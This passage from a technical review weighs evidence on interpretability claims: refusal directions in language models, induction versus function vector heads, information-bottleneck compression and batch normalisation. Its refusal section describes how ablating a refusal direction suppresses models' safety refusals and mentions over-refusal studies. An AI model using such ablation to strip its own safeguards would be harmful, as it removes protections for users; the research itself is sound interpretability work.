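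The researchers had selected these prompts because Gemma 2 refused all of them before the ablation, so only Gemma's results show the same model before and after. With the direction ablated, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety prompts. By the earlier formula, the safety direction's necessity for these refusals is between 0.55 and 0.66. More than half of Gemma's refusals of unclear or impossible requests depended on a direction that the researchers had computed from dangerous requests.

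Joad and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to additional components outside the safety direction. Another possibility is that the ablation removed only part of a common control. If the refusal signal lies along *c*, removing *d* leaves a fraction of it equal to

1 − (*c*·*d*)²

With a similarity of 0.7, about half the signal survives ablation. This would also explain why most directions from a single category transferred poorly to other categories when ablated, although nearly any direction worked when added. Adding a direction more strongly can make up for a small overlap, but ablation can't remove more of a direction than is there. A direction computed from all the categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly. That fits a common component, but the mixed direction might also be a sum of separate ones, like the average of the praise and agreement directions in the work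 on sycophancy.

### A shared core with specialised features

Joad and colleagues looked for common parts in the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked the 16,384 features by how much more often each was active when the model refused a prompt than when it answered one, and kept the top 1,000. In each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists.

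They propose that refusal has a shared core plus a tail of specialised features, such as ones for legal disclaimers or for replies like "I don't understand". The core would determine whether the model refuses, and the specialised features would determine how. Steering with the ten top-ranked features for a category raised refusals much more than steering with random features, so the features they found do affect refusal.

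The size of the core is less certain. If far fewer than 1,000 features respond to refusal, the rest of every list consists of unrelated features, and the same ones could appear on all the lists. Seven high-ranking features that were active across all the datasets are more convincing, but even these are hard to interpret. A language model labelled one of them as responding to requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but to requests for unsupported media in prompts about the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something both kinds of request have in common, or the labels may only describe whichever prompts the labeller was given.

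### Separate causes, one decision

Similar effects don't show that refusals have a similar cause, because several processes can feed into one decision. A smoke detector and a burglar alarm can both be wired to the same siren. Someone who connects a battery to either wire will hear the same noise, but the two devices detect different things. In a model, one process might detect danger and another might detect missing information, with both adding to the same control direction. The table compares that design with two others:

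| Intervention | One upstream process for all refusals | Separate upstream processes, one decision | Separate mechanisms throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a refusal direction | refusals rise | refusals rise | refusals rise |
| Remove the direction that carries the decision on dangerous requests | all refusals fall | all refusals fall | only safety refusals fall |
| Remove the process that detects danger | all refusals fall | only safety refusals fall | only safety refusals fall |

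Adding a direction can't tell any of the three designs apart. Removing the decision direction can show that the decision is shared, but not whether its causes are. Testing whether the causes are shared requires intervening earlier in the computation.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two causes of refusal in a more controlled way. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as details about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as private details about a real person. The other two prompts are nearly identical to these, but the model should answer them.

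Son and colleagues report the similarity between the two refusal directions at the layer where it was highest. Across six models, these maximum values ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, well above the 0.5 that an equilateral triangle would give. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to be closer to each other than to ordinary requests.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified prompts that exceeded the model's knowledge with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained on missing-knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The second probe may have learned to recognise invented names, which would work on its own prompts but not on the others. As with the truth probes, its failure doesn't show that there is no common direction.

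Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The commitment uses the shared direction, which promotes words such as "sorry". The two kinds of refusal differ markedly only in the last layers, where refusals for missing knowledge favour words such as "presently" and safety refusals favour words such as "illegal" or "privacy".

This account describes the wording of refusals better than their cause. A model must detect that a person is invented or that a phone number is private before it has grounds to refuse, so some process specific to each case must come before the commitment to refuse. The study's own data fit this, because the lopsided transfer is already present in early layers. Adding either direction made models refuse ordinary prompts more often, though the size of the effect varied between models. The study did not test which refusals would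 disappear if either upstream process were disabled.

Over-refusal also seems to follow this order. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations in the middle layers group by task, and that attention heads in late layers then commit the model to refusing. Almost no single head was a bottleneck. Many heads can write to the same direction, so one control direction need not mean one component.

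### Cones of directions

Even refusals of harmful requests may depend on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for regions in which every direction controls refusal. A direction counted as controlling refusal if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it reduced refusals without disturbing ordinary answers.

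The regions they found are cones. A cone of *N* dimensions contains every direction of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ_N *b*_N

where the *b*'s are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. In two dimensions this is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows, and in three it is like the corner of a room. The λ's can't be negative because subtracting one of the directions would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

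A single control direction, *c*, could explain part of this. If *c* lies in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, its similarity to each of the five edges is 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45, and its similarity to every other direction in the cone is higher. Steering along any of these directions would therefore increase the signal along *c*. Ablation is harder to explain, because removing one edge would leave 80% of that signal. If refusals still fall sharply, either refusal requires nearly all of the signal, or the removed direction has some effect besides its contribution to *c*.

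### When perpendicular directions are not independent

Wollschläger and colleagues did not assume that perpendicular directions belong to separate mechanisms. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular and *v* has length 1, removing *v* from the activations doesn't change how much of *r* they contain:

*r*·(*h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*) = *r*·*h*

But this holds only at the point of the ablation. If a component in the next layer reads *v* and writes *r*, removing *v* will also reduce *r* from that layer on. Wollschläger and colleagues tested a direction perpendicular to the usual refusal direction and found that removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

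They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer under study. Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did, although the effect weakened with each additional direction they found. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one. Removing several of the usual refusal directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, so the increase doesn't come simply from removing more directions.

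Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results do suggest several routes, but they use "independent" to mean only that the routes don't affect each other. The routes could still feed into one decision. They also optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. And because they searched with harmful requests, the cones don't show how a model handles incomplete ones.

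### What is left of the original claim

Arditi and colleagues' claim that one direction strongly influences refusals of harmful requests in many open chat models still holds, and later studies keep finding such a direction. The cones and the independent directions are evidence that it is not the only direction that matters, even for safety refusals. Some refusals of other kinds also remained after the direction was ablated.

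Some evidence supports the broader but weaker claim that refusals with different causes partly share a control. The best evidence is that Gemma lost more than half its non-safety refusals, and Son and colleagues' results with matched prompts also support the claim. The steering results add little. All the studies used open models, and the comparisons between kinds of refusal mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models may differ in how much their refusals share a control.

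To show that the causes are also separate, researchers would have to intervene on them directly. Using matched prompts, they could disrupt the process that responds to danger and check that safety refusals fall while the model still responds as usual to requests with missing information. They could then disrupt the process that responds to missing information and check for the opposite pattern. If they predicted both results in advance, and ablating random directions did not reproduce them, it would be hard to argue that a single upstream process causes both kinds of refusal. If disrupting either process weakened both kinds and left unrelated abilities intact, a common cause would look more likely.

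Researchers would also have to show that each process acts through the shared control. One way is to disrupt the process but restore the control's normal value. If the refusals return, the process was working through that control, and if they don't, it affects refusal in some other way.

Refusal rates alone would not be enough in some of the most important cases. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) says it is unclear whether the usual refusal mechanism makes models refuse to engage with users who disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppressing that mechanism might get a model to reply, but researchers would still have to check whether the reply was good.

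## Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Olsson and colleagues made the much broader proposal that these heads account for most in-context learning. Other researchers have since tested this proposal by ablating heads in trained models and by training models in ways that don't reward copying.

### How the copying works

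Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again, and the model has to predict the next token. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token in the text so far (both are vectors), and gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Two heads in different layers complete the sequence with B as follows:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds a record of A to B's vector.
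2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any key containing a record of A.
3. B's key contains that record, so the induction head attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B into the vector at the second A, which raises B's score as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because step 2 relies on a record that an earlier layer has written. According to Barez and colleagues, the two heads together are sufficient for the behaviour in a small two-layer model. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even for random tokens that never appeared together in training.

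Exact copying can't explain how a model gives an answer that is nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that induction heads in larger models also match patterns more loosely. If the text contains A* followed by B*, and later reaches A, which resembles A*, the head would promote something that resembles B*. For example, A and A* might be the same word in French and English. Most of the claim's scope depends on this looser matching.

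### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Some of the small models had only attention heads, and others also had MLPs. The largest model had 13 billion parameters.

Their first argument was that induction heads formed in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their drop in loss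 stayed small.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect if they had started copying. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

For the second argument, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention heads so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key:

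new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

The model learns *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. This shows that making induction easier is enough to cause the jump, but large models might also use other mechanisms.

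The third argument came from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models.

The fourth was a set of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. In one, each line of the prompt named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ended with a number for that combination of categories, such as "June grape: 1". One head that met the strict definition of an induction head also put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, even though the words differed.

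The last two arguments were less direct. In small models, Olsson and colleagues could read the copying mechanism from the weights, and they saw how the same mechanism could match more abstract features. Finally, all the measurements looked alike in small and large models, so they thought it simplest to suppose that the mechanism was the same too. They graded each argument for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning:

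| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changed keys | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Examples of abstract matching | none | none | plausibility only |
| Mechanism read from weights | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
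| Similarity of small and large models | none | none | analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the best evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, as strong in both kinds of small model and medium in large ones. The paper acknowledges that some of the large models had only 15 training snapshots, which made a coincidence in timing less surprising in those models. It also acknowledges that the mechanism could change later in training while the loss difference stayed the same.

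### Two measures with one name

The loss difference levelled off at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. Larger models are usually much better at learning a task from examples, so a score that barely changes with size probably measures something else.

That other ability, few-shot learning, is the narrower sense of "in-context learning". Researchers measure it by giving the model a few worked examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, up:", and counting how often it answers correctly (here, "down"). Olsson and colleagues knew about both senses and chose the loss difference because it was more general and didn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two measures to correlate on average.

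The measures can give different results because ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases but few lists of worked examples. If a model copied every repeated phrase perfectly but could do nothing else with its context, its loss would fall as the text got longer and there was more to copy, but it would never answer "down". Another model that learned tasks well from examples but copied badly could have a small loss difference.

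### Function vector heads

Few-shot learning may depend on a different type of attention head. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers found that some activations carry a compact description of the task in the prompt, which one group called a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make the model produce an antonym even if the prompt contains no examples of antonyms. Function vector heads are the attention heads that supply these vectors.

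Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified them with a procedure from the earlier work:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and averaged the head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers within each prompt, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced the head's output with the average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

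In symbols, the head's score on a shuffled prompt is

P(correct answer | head's output replaced by its task average) − P(correct answer | no replacement)

If the model gives "down" a probability of 0.05 after the shuffle and 0.12 with the average inserted, the head scores 0.07. The average is taken over many prompts with different words, so it mostly carries what they share, which is the task. When Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top heads and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts, most models recovered most of their accuracy.

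Yin and Steinhardt scored induction heads quite differently. They showed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed it in the first copy.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt computed an induction score and a function vector score for every attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They classed the top 2% of heads on the first score as induction heads and the top 2% on the second as function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%.

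The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score. If researchers ablate the top 10% of heads by induction score, they therefore remove a function vector head at the 92nd percentile, which they would have kept if they had ablated only the top 5%. Any loss of accuracy from the larger ablation might come from losing function vector heads, even if no head is classed as both types.

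To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads with high induction scores but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over the task prompts, and compared the results with those from ablating randomly chosen heads. They tested the models on tasks they had not used to find the function vector heads.

Ablating induction heads without sparing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than random ablation did. When function vector heads were spared, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as random ablation in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy a great deal, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar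 effects.

The loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced it more than ablating function vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than a random one. Together with the few-shot results, this is a double dissociation, which a single mechanism would not produce if both measures got worse as that mechanism weakened.

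*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models: a standard transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that ran some of its layers repeatedly. Few-shot accuracy depended more on induction heads in the last two than in the standard model, especially when the ablation removed many heads. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning may therefore depend on a model's design as well as its size.

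The comparison between the two kinds of head slightly favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads because they raise the probability of correct few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. We would therefore expect function vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy almost by definition, and testing on new tasks only partly removes this advantage. This makes the claim that function vector heads drive few-shot learning less informative than the same claim about induction heads would have been. The finding that induction heads hardly matter when function vector heads are left intact doesn't have this problem, because it rests on a comparison with random heads.

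### Why an earlier ablation gave a different answer

Crosbie and Shutova reported that ablation supported the original claim. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), which summarises their work, ablating the top induction heads significantly reduced performance on a range of language and abstract pattern-recognition tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt think that such studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads scoring high as both induction heads and function vector heads. Their results support this, since they also found an effect when they ablated induction heads, but no longer found one when they spared the function vector heads. They tested this explanation only on their own models and tasks, so it is a likely but not directly tested account of Crosbie and Shutova's result. Induction heads may themselves also matter for abstract patterns whose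 continuation depends on something earlier in the prompt, as the experiment with artificial token sequences suggests.

Because the ablation spared the function vector heads, it shows only that induction heads aren't necessary while those heads are present. Induction heads might still be able to do some of the same work. The reverse ablation limits this possibility, because induction heads couldn't make up for the loss of the function vector heads.

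### Do function vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Induction heads might also matter for few-shot learning as a stage that a model has to pass through in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. They saw no function vector heads become induction heads.

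Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex one. These heads might instead do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because they serve more purposes. Yin and Steinhardt think this explanation fits less well with the fact that function vector heads with low induction scores are important.

Researchers have to interfere with induction heads during training to find out whether few-shot learning depends on those heads forming first. The timing and the history of individual heads don't show this dependence, because one mechanism can form before another without being necessary for it.

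### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried several ways to suppress induction heads. They first penalised the attention pattern typical of these heads. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place. When they instead reset the weights of any head that began to act as an induction head, a small model developed about three times as many such heads as normal.

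They then removed the training incentive to copy. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, so it learns nothing from predicting a token whose loss doesn't count. In their method, called HAPAX, a token's loss doesn't count if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the text. If "Mr Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count, but the second "Mr" does unless the token before it is also the same. The model still receives the whole text as input. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

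Two models, each with a billion parameters, were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. On repeated random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. It also did worse on most tasks where the answer is a word in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

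The HAPAX model had fewer tokens to learn from, and that alone might have weakened its copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens excluded at random. At that point it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens they excluded, rather than how many.

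### What the model still learned

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five examples with other countries. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, however, so the correct one may happen to appear among the examples. They therefore ran every task a second time with examples that never contained the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

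| Type of task | Normal model, ordinary prompts | HAPAX, ordinary prompts | Normal model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering longer texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
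| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The models were about equally accurate overall with ordinary prompts. When the answer was excluded, they differed by a statistically significant amount on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them. The two models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. Both were more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not just recalling facts.

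The 26 wins out of 28 overstate the HAPAX model's ability, because the test favours what it learned in training. Wherever the loss counted in HAPAX training, the correct token was never one that had already followed the current token in the same text. A model can use this pattern to rule such tokens out. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it would avoid "Athens" and "Beijing" after the last colon, which always helps when the examples never contain the answer.

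The normal model has the opposite problem. If a review can only be positive or negative, excluding the correct answer leaves all five examples with the other label, so a model that copies labels will be wrong nearly every time. The normal model's accuracy at classifying reviews fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The HAPAX model is unlikely to have become better at judging reviews when its examples became less informative.

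The tasks on word forms and translation give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer made almost no difference to them. The HAPAX model formed 78.2% of past tenses and 76.6% of plurals correctly, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the normal model. Some of this lead may come from avoiding mistaken copies of earlier answers. But the result would count against the original claim even if the HAPAX model had learned the tasks only about as well as a model with normal copying.

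These models are small and have low accuracy on many of the tasks, and the main results come from one training run per model. Şahin and colleagues report similar trends in two more sets of runs and in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

### What the loss difference was measuring

The HAPAX experiment also tested Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In the normal model, this difference improved suddenly early in training, but in the HAPAX model it seemed to get worse as training went on, even though the model was learning new tasks from examples. Anyone who used the measure to track few-shot learning would have concluded that the HAPAX model was losing that ability.

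Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the measure using only texts in which copying couldn't predict either the 50th or the 500th token. The sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared, and there was no clear difference between the two models. The jump that Olsson and colleagues had observed therefore seems to come mainly from copying. That supports their explanation of the jump, but it also means the jump provides little evidence about how models learn tasks whose answers they can't copy.

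### The copying that remained

HAPAX reduced the number of induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point scored above 80% for attending to the token that a repeated sequence would predict. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. The HAPAX model also slowly learned some copying, although its training did little to encourage it. If the normal model's copying accuracy stayed near 94%, a 66% drop would leave the HAPAX model at about 32%, up from 13% at step 5,000.

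A head can attend to the right token without copying it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made that token less likely to come next, compared with two of ten in the normal model. Such heads might help a model rule out words it has already seen. Some of the matching may come from chance features of the starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained network the output of a trained layer that contained a previous-token head, the highest matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

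The experiment therefore can't show that models with no induction heads would learn new tasks from examples, since a little copying early in training may be enough. But it is evidence against the idea that models need the sudden, large-scale formation of induction heads. If few-shot learning depended heavily on copying, losing two thirds of the copying should have delayed or weakened it.

A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This reduced copying by 89%, but it excluded 52.5% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9% with ordinary prompts. Accuracy may have dropped because the remaining copying mattered, or only because the model lost too much other training. A control with 52.5% of tokens excluded at random would help separate these explanations, but the random control matched only the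 milder version. The stricter model still named capitals correctly 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the normal model, and it translated better than either of the other two.

A normal model may also learn tasks in a different way from a HAPAX model. Ablating two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost less accuracy. This doesn't prove that the normal model relied on induction, because previous-token heads also do other things, such as joining the pieces of a word. Still, the HAPAX model learns without much copying, so it doesn't show how a model that copies a lot works. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations of normally trained models are better evidence of that.

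### Looser matching and the original claim

Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads exist in models of many sizes, that they copy in the way described, and that their formation explains most of the sudden improvement in the loss difference. In small attention-only models, induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning by that measure. The claim that they account for most in-context learning fails for few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters, at least for the heads that copy exact sequences. A model also doesn't seem to need these heads to form suddenly before it can learn new tasks from examples.

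The proposal about looser matching is harder to settle. Şahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feucht and colleagues that found separate "concept induction" circuits, which matter more than ordinary induction heads for tasks such as translation. These circuits may apply the same algorithm to whole words or meanings instead of tokens, using different heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how three models with three to four billion parameters choose between two labels after seeing up to 12 examples. It describes the heads that retrieve the label as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

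Function vector heads may not be a single kind either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them worked against the correct answer. Replacing "induction heads explain in-context learning" with "function vector heads explain it" could repeat the mistake of treating different kinds of heads as one.

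The original claim may still be right about much of few-shot learning if induction heads include any head that finds something similar earlier in the context and passes on what went with it. But this broader definition would need a test that a head can fail, like the original test with repeated random tokens, and researchers would have to apply that test before they know which heads matter for the task.

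## Changing a network's design to test a proposed common cause

If one principle causes several phenomena, a network built without it should show none of them, and changing an unrelated part of the design should leave them all in place. Testing this requires training new networks. Şahin and colleagues changed the training loss to suppress copying, but researchers can also change parts of the network itself. Retraining can show whether a phenomenon needs the proposed cause to develop, while ablation shows what an already trained network depends on.

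The redesigned network has to perform about as well as the original, because a network that learns badly may lose many phenomena at once. The redesigned network may also produce a phenomenon in another way. In that case, the proposed cause is not necessary for the phenomenon, though it may still produce it in the original design.

### Fitting and compression

A network generalises if it does well on data it didn't see in training. According to the information bottleneck theory, many kinds of network generalise for the same reason: they learn to discard information they don't need for the answer.

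The theory relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a network's input X and one layer's activations T, it is

I(X; T) = sum over all x and t of P(x, t) × log₂ [ P(x, t) ÷ (P(x) × P(t)) ]

This is the average of the quantity that Myrvold used for single facts. Suppose the input is one of four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs, and the network has to name the animal. If a layer responds differently to every picture, I(X; T) is 2 bits. If it responds in one way to both cats and in another to both dogs, I(X; T) is only 1 bit, but that bit is all the network needs for the answer Y. In the theory, the ideal layer minimises

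I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where β sets how much weight to give to information about the answer.

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this idea to deep networks in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested it in 2017. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), they trained a simple network and estimated both quantities for each layer throughout training. Both rose at first as the network fitted the data. I(X; T) then fell during a second, much longer phase, although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded compression. They saw the same two phases on other datasets and concluded that compression is why deep networks generalise.

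### Replacing tanh with ReLU

If that conclusion is right, any network that generalises should compress, whichever activation function its neurons apply to the weighted sum of their inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

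Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review the results in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). The tanh network compressed, but in the ReLU network, information about the input seemed to rise steadily in every layer except the last. The last layer showed some compression, and it used the sigmoid function, which flattens at both ends like tanh. A larger network trained on handwritten digits gave the same contrast. The compression phase therefore seemed to come from the flat ends of the activation function rather than from anything general about learning.

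ReLU networks generalise well, so this is a serious problem for the theory. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in deep learning, also cites a 2019 study that found networks with no activation function could generalise without compressing.

### What the estimates were measuring

Researchers usually estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins and treating all values in a bin as the same. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 equally often, and the bins are 0.1 wide. With a weight of 1, tanh turns these inputs into about 0.20, 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 10, all four outputs lie between 0.96 and 1, so they share a bin and the estimate drops to zero. A ReLU neuron with the same weight outputs 2, 5, 10 and 15, which fall into different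 bins, so the estimate stays at 2 bits.

Neither neuron has lost any information, since tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs. In a network without randomness, an input always produces the same activations. If 4,096 equally likely inputs all produce different activations, I(X; T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X; T) is infinite for all the standard activation functions, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out. The falling curves in the original experiment therefore can't have shown a fall in I(X; T). According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, they reflected clustering, in which the activations for different inputs move closer together until they share a bin.

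*Information Bottleneck* avoids the problem by using quantised networks, whose activations take only a limited number of values, which makes the mutual information finite and exactly computable. The activation functions still differed: with tanh, only the last hidden layer compressed, and with ReLU, no hidden layer did, although the output layer showed both phases. Networks with many neurons per layer showed no compression even at low precision, because they had enough distinct states to represent every input differently.

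### The defenders' replies

Some defenders of the theory have reported compression in ReLU networks after all. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several such studies. One found it in a ReLU network for recognising digits, and another found it with both ReLU and linear activations after adding noise, which makes the mutual information finite. A third found it only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and not in ordinary training. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses better estimates of mutual information to argue that compression occurs. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains information irrelevant to the task.

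These replies show that compression isn't limited to tanh, but they don't establish that it explains generalisation. The compression they report depends on the penalty, the data or the estimator, and networks can generalise without those conditions. To support the original claim, defenders would need to show that preventing compression harms generalisation while the network still fits its training data.

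*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) instead adds a function to the theory, so that information about the input falls if a parameter is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The extended theory fits both tanh and ReLU networks, but if researchers choose the parameter after seeing the curves, neither result could have been evidence against it.

Researchers still use the theory and still disagree about it. *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the evidence on compression inconsistent, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, from October 2026, cites Saxe and colleagues' result alongside studies that found the opposite. Activations do seem to cluster in some networks, but compression has failed the test as the common cause of generalisation in all of them.

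### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, and it made deep networks much easier to train. During training, a network processes its examples in batches. For each activation *y*, the method computes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* over the batch and replaces *y* with

*γ* × (*y* − *μ*) ÷ *σ* + *b*

where the network learns the scale *γ* and the shift *b*. Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a batch. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer then changes so that the values become 12, 14, 16 and 18, the normalised values stay the same. Once training is over, the network uses averages of *μ* and *σ* from training, since it may have to process one example at a time.

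Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. A layer that has adapted to inputs around 5 has to adapt again when they move to 15, and in a deep network small changes can build up from layer to layer. This idea explained both why deep networks were slow to train and why normalising helped. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) cites Lipton and Steinhardt's objection that nobody had rigorously shown that the method worked by reducing this shift.

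In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added to the activations after normalisation. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the next layer never received a stable distribution. If stability explained the benefit of batch normalisation, the noise should have cancelled it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without.

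They also measured the shift directly and found that it was about the same with batch normalisation as without it, or larger. Some other ways of normalising increased the shift above its level in an ordinary network and still made training faster. Reducing the shift therefore can't be what the successful methods have in common.

### A smoother loss

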